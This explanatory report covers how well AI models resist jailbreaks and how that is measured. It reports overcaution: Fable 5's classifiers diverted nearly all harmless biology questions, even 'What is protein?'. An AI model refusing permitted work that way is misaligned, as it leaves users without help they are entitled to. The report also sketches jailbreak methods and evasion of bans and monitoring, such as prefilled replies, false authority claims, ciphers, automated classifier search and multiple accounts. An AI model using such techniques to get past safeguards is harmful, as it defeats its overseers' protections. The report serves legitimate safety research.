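Anthropic set the widest margin for biology, and at launch Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic reported that its safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but scientists encountered them far more often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, or 55.56% if refusals counted as wrong answers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gave "What is protein?" as its example of a question for testing the filters.

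In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biological questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually go through, while virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remain blocked. Anthropic partly moved the threshold and partly trained the classifier to draw finer distinctions, and only the second change can reduce false positives without missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content, but the announcement doesn't include the share of harmful requests it misses.

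Cybersecurity followed in September with Fable 5.1. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as telling users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, but an attacker who knows the defence will try others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

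The 12 defences included added instructions to the model, training on known attacks, filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. The attacks were mostly existing ideas applied repeatedly. A program proposed a prompt, scored the result, kept what looked promising and tried again. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a set of cases that both attempted, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

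Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, see the same pattern here as in image recognition. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that failing to break one is useful evidence only if the testers tried hard.

Several of these attacks were easier than an attack on Claude would be. Many of the defences protected against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Most of the filters were small classifiers, and the automated attacker could see their confidence scores, which a hosted service would hide. The team also allowed itself a lot of computing power, because it was testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that would take.

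Anthropic's competitions measure how much work a jailbreak takes. Even a breakable system can take an expert a week to break, which may be long enough for the company to notice. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief trial before the launch. Anthropic's stated goal is to make such jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Achieving that depends on what happens after the classifiers have made their decisions.

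### Review, account bans and retraining

Anthropic keeps traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Reviewers also use the data to find false positives. The rule also covers business customers who reach the models through other companies' clouds. Anthropic says that it uses the data only for safety, does not train new models on it, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes nearly all of it after 30 days.

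Monitoring is most useful while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. In Anthropic's tests of its older pair of classifiers, testers sent on average about 53,000 queries for each serious jailbreak they found, and they could keep trying after the classifiers blocked them. On the public service, someone who triggered the classifiers that often would stand out. Anthropic says it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigate them more closely.

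Looking for repeated blocks also partly avoids the base-rate problem. If each harmless request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, fewer than one in 6,000 innocent users who sent 100 requests would be blocked at least three times. But some users get many more false positives than others. A toxicologist who asks about poisons all day may trigger the same classifier repeatedly, so somebody has to check what the user was doing before closing the account.

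Closing an account stops a person only until they open another, as the resellers who supplied Claude to Chinese companies did. A ban also doesn't stop others from using a jailbreak that the banned user has already shared, and people who copy a ready-made prompt leave no failed attempts for the developer to detect.

The developer has to block the jailbreak technique itself. Anthropic runs a permanent reward scheme for universal jailbreaks, and one aim listed in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to test whether the company's monitoring detects them. When a report comes in, staff can add examples of the new technique to the training data and retrain the classifier, as they did within weeks of Amazon's report on Fable 5. Anthropic has also promised a team that watches the main reporting channels around the clock. Retraining under pressure usually increases false positives, because the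 quickest way to block a new disguise also blocks harmless requests that look like it.

### When layers multiply protection

Engineers call the use of several imperfect safeguards together defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The chance that an attack gets through two layers is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

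Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. If they miss the same attacks, they will still miss 10%, and the second layer adds only cost and false positives.

Some of Anthropic's layers miss different attacks. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the first competition against parts of the system. About 14% succeeded against safety training alone, 2% when they added the input classifier, and 0.5% when they also added the output classifier. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the prompts that had got past the other two layers. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar judgements than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers, which needed more computation.

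Both studies measured overlap on existing attacks, but an attacker who adapts will look for prompts that all the layers miss. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried, even when they combined several, and concluded that stacking more filters does not solve the underlying problem. They still consider filters worth having because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

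Layers are likely to share a weakness when they learn from the same material. The probe and the classifier in Anthropic's system both learned from examples generated from one constitution, so both would probably miss a danger that the constitution's writers forgot. Layers can also fail together when one depends on another to detect a problem. If reviewers look only at conversations that a classifier has flagged, a jailbreak that gets past the classifier also escapes review.

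Layers of protection work best together when getting past one makes the next harder to pass or the answer less useful. Disguising a prompt well enough to get past the exchange classifier may also confuse the model. The fall in Opus 4's science scores suggests this, although Zhu and colleagues' results indicate that more capable models lose less performance. Account rules use information that a cleverly worded prompt can't change, such as who pays for the account and how many times they have already been blocked.

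The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers separately and together, since parts that work alone can fail in combination. In Anthropic's first competition, for example, the classifier correctly flagged the answers in one report, but a programming error elsewhere in the system kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens after each flag. The report had at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak.

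## How resistant are models to jailbreaks today, and how is this measured?

Some recent models fail against jailbreaks that anyone can copy from the internet, while the best defended can take an expert many hours to jailbreak. Researchers measure resistance by how often attacks succeed, how much time or money it takes to find an attack that works reliably, and how useful the resulting answers are. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

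### Attack success rates

An attack success rate is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on which attacks the testers try.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is an extreme case of weak resistance to jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the American non-profit FAR.AI, sent it requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's own API. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. A prompt that falsely claimed special authority took 45 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time. An attack that supplied the start of the model's reply, using the weakness that Qi and colleagues had measured in Llama, took 150 minutes and had the same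 success rate.

The success rate against this model is therefore 0% or 100%, depending on the attack. The cloud company Ubicloud tested the same model with two attack methods published in 2023 and scored its resistance to jailbreaks at 93.5 out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100. A stranger could get DeepSeek's model to answer almost anything in a quarter of an hour, but those two scores alone make it look only slightly weaker than Anthropic's.

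DeepSeek could block the old jailbreak on its own service, but it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best models. Because the model's safeguards are weak, people who jailbreak it can get roughly the capabilities that the best models had in August 2025.

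MLCommons says that testers often use informal collections of attacks and label the results inconsistently, so two organisations may be measuring resistance to different things. In February 2026 it proposed sorting attacks by how they work, covering each type systematically, and testing every model with and without the attack.

### Four models under the same conditions

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four hosted models, in the most thorough public comparison so far. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations that a program picked at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand.

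Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical questions whose answers have few innocent uses, and the other half were openly malicious. To save money, they tested a combination on all 72 requests in a subject only if it had passed two small trials. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

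| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200, if one exists | Over $14,200, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, 46% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 2% of the random ones. The prices therefore apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but does not know which techniques work well. An expert with the same software would pay much less, and an amateur without it might pay more.

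The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI got by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

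The second estimate assumes an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. It also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten variations of one trick amount to one weakness. For hacking requests to Grok, the simple average is $24 and the second estimate is $206. The absolute prices are evidently imprecise, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried.

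Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), incorrectly says that a $58 attack on Grok worked "across every domain we tested". The search probably failed on biology because all four companies filter it separately. When the team sent the biology requests without any jailbreak, Google's service rejected nearly all of them before Gemini wrote anything, but it rejected almost none of the requests on other subjects. Grok's service rejected more than 80% of the biology requests.

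Grok sometimes answered dangerous questions without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each undisguised request ten times, and Grok answered 7 of the 36 technical questions on radiological and nuclear weapons at least once, along with 4 of the 36 on explosives and 3 of the 36 on hacking. Fable 5 answered none on any subject.

An automated judge, built on a small OpenAI model, counted an answer as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. To test the judge, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score the required 75%. Many jailbreaks of Grok passed, so the misses were probably less even, but the published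 counts are still more likely to be too low than too high.

Other comparisons give a similar order. The security vendor F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its August index. Companies also differed widely in the previous generation of models. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models from that generation and measured attack success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model.

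### What it means to find no universal jailbreak

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show that none exists, even among the combinations it could have tried. Suppose a share p of all the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks. The chance of picking 1,000 at random without hitting one would be

(1 − p)^1000

This drops below 5% only when p is above about 0.3%. The result is therefore compatible with 0.3% of the 100 million combinations working, which would be 300,000 jailbreaks.

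The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning. It is the least that an attacker would probably have to spend on this kind of random search, and it depends on how long FAR.AI searched as well as on how good the safeguards are. If FAR.AI had searched twice as long and found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled.

Attackers can also search for jailbreaks more effectively by adapting their prompts to the model's responses. The FAR.AI team left out such attacks and tested only fixed prompts. Its head, Adam Gleave, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

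Different tests of GPT-5.6 gave different results. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, and that they worked throughout long tasks in which the model used tools. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 fixed prompts on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no jailbreaks. Both results can be correct, because the institute's testers could adapt their attacks and worked on versions that OpenAI had not yet fixed.

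Fable 5 has a better record, since testers found no universal jailbreak before its launch, but the UK institute made progress towards one, which is a reason not to call the model unbreakable. Amazon's researchers jailbroke it before FAR.AI's test, but the leaderboard would not have counted a technique that gives access to only one kind of task.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. FAR.AI excluded it as too expensive to run at scale because it searches by repeatedly querying its target. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tried the results of one such search on three Claude models older than Fable 5, using 25 harmful biology requests. Between 92% and 100% of the requests got past Anthropic's classifier. Most of the other jailbreaks they tried almost never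 got a request past it. They measured only whether the classifier blocked a request, not whether Anthropic's staff would have noticed the search and closed the account.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute usually measures resistance by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The standard is demanding because the jailbreak must extract forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers had found such a jailbreak for every system they had examined.

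However, the experts were taking longer to find jailbreaks. For two leading models released six months apart, the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The jailbreak they used on the older model was already public, but they had to invent one for the newer model. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

This comparison covers two unnamed models in the subject that companies defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) described a single model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company can therefore truthfully publish impressive test results for biology while its model remains easy to jailbreak on other subjects. Davies also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak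 than closed ones.

The institute found almost no relationship between how capable models were, as measured by graduate-level science questions, and how well they withstood attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation). It concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. FAR.AI's results fit this, since neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro is a weak model. Grok 4.5 did improve on Grok 4.3 in biology, where the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, FAR.AI found about as many universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 as of Grok 4.3, or more.

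Hours of expert work are easier to relate to a real attacker than a success rate is, but they measure only the effort needed to discover a jailbreak. Someone who finds a finished jailbreak on social media, as FAR.AI did for DeepSeek, needs almost none of that effort. The number of hours also depends on who the experts are and how many of them try.

The newest models seem harder to jailbreak than those from early summer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks.

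### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A low success rate can be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The company Gray Swan publishes estimates of p for current models, using attacks it collects through public jailbreaking competitions. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated the chance of getting forbidden help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The chances were slightly higher for biological weapons, at 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2% respectively. The table applies the formula to the chemical weapons figures.

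| Independent attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 69% | 95% |
| 100 | 76% | 90% | 99.7% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Astra at least once in about 50 attempts, and Neon in about 12. A single break is much less than a universal jailbreak.

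Earlier models looked very weak in tests that repeated the same attacks. In the UK institute's 2024 tests, four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If the attempts were independent, a 37% chance of a harmful response on each attempt would be enough to reach 90%.

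But real attempts are rarely independent. Gray Swan's figures are averages over many attacks. In the extreme case, 1.4% of the attacks might work on Astra every time and the rest never. An attacker who sent one of the others 50 times would then never succeed, and the 51% would be far too high. For a skilled attacker, the formula may instead give too low an answer, because someone who learns from each refusal and changes the prompt has a rising chance of success.

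Gray Swan's competition results suggest that jailbreak success depends heavily on who is trying. In one set of results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. If everyone had sent the average number of messages, each with an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. Some of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few messages, but such a concentration is hard to explain without large differences in skill or persistence. Success rates also vary by model. In the latest competition, which ended on November 27, they ranged from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

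Account bans reduce the number of attempts (n), not the chance that each attempt succeeds (p). If OpenAI closed an account after five failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success against Astra would be 7% instead of 51%. With ten accounts, the attacker would be back to 50 attempts. So the protection a ban adds depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the company can tell that the same person is behind all ten accounts.

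### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may comply and still give a bad answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of quality and proposed a way to measure it. Judging whether bomb instructions are any good takes expertise, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare with. The researchers instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke those models.

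In one version of the experiment, researchers reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs, so that the model's ordinary safety training made it refuse to solve them. They also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and kept only those the model could still solve, to make sure that odd wording alone wasn't causing the mistakes.

The tax is the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

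tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak. Accuracy under the jailbreak is calculated only from the questions the model answers, so refusals are excluded. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems and 45% of the answers it gives under a jailbreak are right, the tax is 50%.

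"The Jailbreak Tax" tested jailbreaks on models that had been made to refuse mathematics questions. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals, but the accuracy of the answers fell by up to 92% when another model rewrote the request. It hardly fell when the attacker filled the prompt with examples of a model complying. A test that counted only refusals would have rated these attacks about equally dangerous.

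The tax has since become much smaller for the best models. Zhu and colleagues measured it in 2026 with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of science questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average loss was 7.7% for Opus 4.6 and much larger for Haiku 4.5. This is largely because 19 of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and more capable models handle disguised text better. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

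Jailbreaks reduce a model's performance more on tasks that require reasoning. Across all the models, performance fell 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment with a long task that required acting as well as answering, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards fell 40%. This is somewhat reassuring, because building a weapon or breaking into a network is more like a long task than a multiple-choice test.

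Some jailbreaks barely reduce a model's ability, though. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, since it misleads the classifier and leaves the question unchanged. Making the attack better at evading the classifier did not make the answers worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under FAR.AI's attacks. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

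FAR.AI's leaderboard does not measure the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. Its judge checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct, so some of the 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok may produce wrong answers.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would tie for first place on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Fable 5 did well partly because Anthropic's checks blocked every undisguised request in the test before the model could answer. At the time, those checks also diverted almost all harmless biology questions to a weaker model.

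On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index meant to correct for this. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, giving more weight to refusals. The index combines five tests, one of which checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreaking techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, so it avoids most of the dual-use requests that developers and customers disagree about.

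Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through the developer's own service but open-weight models without added classifiers, because an attacker would leave those out. The comparison is realistic about what an attacker would face, but it is a poor measure of which company trained its model better. The test is also modest because it uses common techniques. A good score means that a model balances caution and usefulness for ordinary users and unskilled attackers, but it doesn't measure how long an expert would need to jailbreak it.

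### Announcements of universal jailbreaks

A handful of answers can't establish that someone has found a universal jailbreak of a new model, although people sometimes announce one on that basis. To verify the claim, outsiders would need to know which requests the person tried, what share of them worked, whether the answers were correct and which model wrote them. With Fable 5, it can be unclear which model wrote an answer, as the dispute over Pliny's examples showed, because a weaker model answers many of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block.

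Publishing a working jailbreak lets anyone use it, so there is good reason to withhold the evidence. FAR.AI published its methods and totals but removed the details of the attacks from the public version of its report. It sent the full report to the developers before publication and offers it to governments and established security researchers, who can check the results.

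## Why does restricting access depend on resisting jailbreaks?

A developer can vet the users of a dangerous ability as strictly as it likes, but the vetting achieves little if everyone else can jailbreak a public version of the same model. The argument has four premises:

1. A model has a dangerous ability that its developer wants only approved users to have.
2. The developer offers the same model to the public, behind safeguards that block this ability.
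3. The safeguards block the ability but leave it in the model.
4. A jailbreak gets the public version to do what its safeguards would otherwise block.

The ability is therefore available both to approved users and to anyone who can jailbreak the public version, so the restriction is only as strong as that version's resistance to jailbreaks.

A developer can avoid this conclusion by making one of the premises false. It can keep the whole model from the public, or filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that jailbreaks unlock less of the ability. If other public models already offer the same ability, the developer cannot restrict access to it. The fourth premise is true by definition, but it does not specify how much of the ability a jailbreak unlocks or for how long. A jailbreak that works on only one kind of request, or that the company blocks the same afternoon, gives an outsider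 much less than an approved user has.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together on June 9, 2026, fit these premises closely. They are the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, and differ only in which safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's launch plan had three combinations:

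| Who gets it | Hacking requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|
| The public (Fable 5) | Blocked, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers | Mostly blocked, and Opus 4.8 answers |
| Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (Mythos 5) | Allowed | Blocked as for the public |
| A small number of life-science researchers (planned) | Blocked as for the public | Allowed |

Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 when no classifier intervenes, so the two differ only in the reserved subjects. In Anthropic's tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 with its classifiers did about as well as Opus 4.8. Someone with a universal jailbreak for hacking would therefore gain roughly the difference in ability between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In biology, Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could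 significantly help well-resourced groups, though it judges the model to be below its threshold for help with novel weapons.

The release history also shows how much depended on the safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of defenders. It said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Two months later, it judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The new model was no less capable than the one Anthropic had held back, and scored modestly higher on hacking tests, but Anthropic had become more confident that outsiders couldn't easily get at those abilities.

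Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that judgement, but it also had evidence from the bug bounty, expert testing and an outside partner. The partner sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, both plain and combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This result rules out attacks an amateur would copy from the internet, but a specialist could still invent one that works. The US government restricted both models three days after the launch, having learned of a jailbreak of the public one.

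Anthropic kept the pairing for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest hacking abilities of any model it had released. A jailbreak of the public version becomes more valuable as models get better at hacking, so safeguards that deter attackers from one model may not be enough for its successor.

### From structured access to conditions for release

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named and defended the practice of letting people use a model without giving them the model itself. At the time, researchers mostly debated which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane argued that publishing selectively can't separate good uses from bad ones, because anyone who knows enough to use a system well also knows enough to misuse it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers published the model but left out the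 last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate anything unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

A hosted service avoids this dilemma. Users can use the abilities the developer allows without having a copy of the model, and the developer can withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. He considered hosted services much safer against modification and reproduction, because their users have no copy to alter. But jailbreaking a model doesn't require altering it, so the use controls on a hosted model must themselves withstand users who try to get past them.

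Critics of structured access say that it concentrates power in the companies that decide who gets what access. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubted that open release spreads power evenly, arguing that if everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still be the ones making arrests. His reply is reasonable, but it gives users no say until somebody sets such rules.

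AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025. These frameworks set out what the companies will do as their models become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all twelve include measures against the misuse of deployed models, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Such a model is already able to give that help, so if OpenAI wants to offer it to the public, the company has to minimise the risk mainly through safeguards that people can't easily get past.

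Most companies use similar versions of two thresholds for hacking, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant".

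In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic recommends a standard for all developers whose models could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. These developers should have a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". If a model could help expert teams create new and worse weapons, its safeguards should also withstand well-funded attackers.

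Legislators have turned some of these promises into obligations. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company can break the law by ignoring its own release conditions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific about what a framework must contain. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They also commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and the code gives jailbreaking as an example.

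METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a framework that a company could adapt to meet both sets of rules. Under the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a company releases a model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. One tier covers models that succeed half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company has to check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities. This produces the arrangement in the four premises, where approved users get those abilities and the public gets a model with safeguards. METR warns that the draft's measures may not be enough for the risks they address.

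None of these documents specifies how many hours a jailbreak should take or how often attacks may succeed. Someone has to interpret the terms "acceptable", "sufficiently minimized" and "strong case", and so far that has mostly been the developer.

### Written arguments that the safeguards will hold

Engineers in fields such as defence write a safety case before they put a dangerous system into use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to AI misuse and distinguishes two forms. A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability or, if it has the ability, that safeguards keep people from misusing it. Developers of the most capable models increasingly have to use the second argument, which fails if jailbreaks are easy.

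*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives the most detailed example, in which a developer tries to show that its model keeps expected harm below some limit. The example considers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend at least two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Paid testers then try to get the model to answer each one, and the developer records how long they take. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but leaves their accounts open to avoid wasting their time. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account to the testers' recorded time.

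The next step converts the testers' hours into risk. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add a delay E(r), the time needed to get those r requests past them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice's chance of success depends only on how many requests the model has answered:

P(success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days) = P(success without safeguards after r/Q days)

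For example, at five requests a day, the novice needs 20 days to make 100 requests to an unrestricted model. If getting those requests past safeguards takes another 80 days, the novice needs 100 days for the same chance of success. Someone who gives up after 30 days gets only about 30 answers, as many as an unrestricted model would give in six days. The safeguards slow the attack without making it impossible, which protects people if few would-be attackers would keep trying for 100 days.

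A universal jailbreak cuts the delay almost to zero. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if one appeared after the model's release. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to rise above the limit, because attackers needed time to carry out their projects. A developer that could fix its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. This is probably too optimistic, since news of a jailbreak could easily attract people who would otherwise not have tried. The argument also fails for harm that takes only days to cause, a problem they leave for future work.

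Anthropic's February 2026 risk report makes an argument of this type about known chemical and biological weapons. It covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which came before Fable 5. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon. It therefore worries most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which it defined in 2025 as those that extract detailed and accurate information for most questions in a subject. It predicted that people could find one through an ordinary internet search on at most one day in every five to ten. If so, an attacker would keep losing access partway through the project.

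As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak made public since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. It was paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were looking for them. It had also hired firms to search criminal markets for jailbreaks on sale. They found none, but Anthropic concedes it can't tell whether none were for sale or the firms failed to get into the right places.

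Jailbreaks that outside testers reported to Anthropic, some through its bug bounty, took longer to fix than the company had hoped. In 2025 it had planned to use powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks, but by February it had made this a lower priority because the results were rarely useful enough to act on. In July it again listed such monitoring among the safeguards of Fable 5. Anthropic was also unsure whether a novice could get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without further help. If so, blocking a jailbreak within a week would be too late. The company still concluded that it met its own recommended standard. That may be right, but the conclusion would be more convincing if someone outside the company had reached it.

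### What changes when a jailbreak becomes public

A simple model shows why it matters so much whether a jailbreak stays private:

expected harmful events = M × J × U × H

M is the number of people who would misuse the ability if they could, and J is the share of them who have a working jailbreak. U is the share of those people the company doesn't stop in time. H is the chance that the model's help leads one of them to cause harm that would not otherwise have happened.

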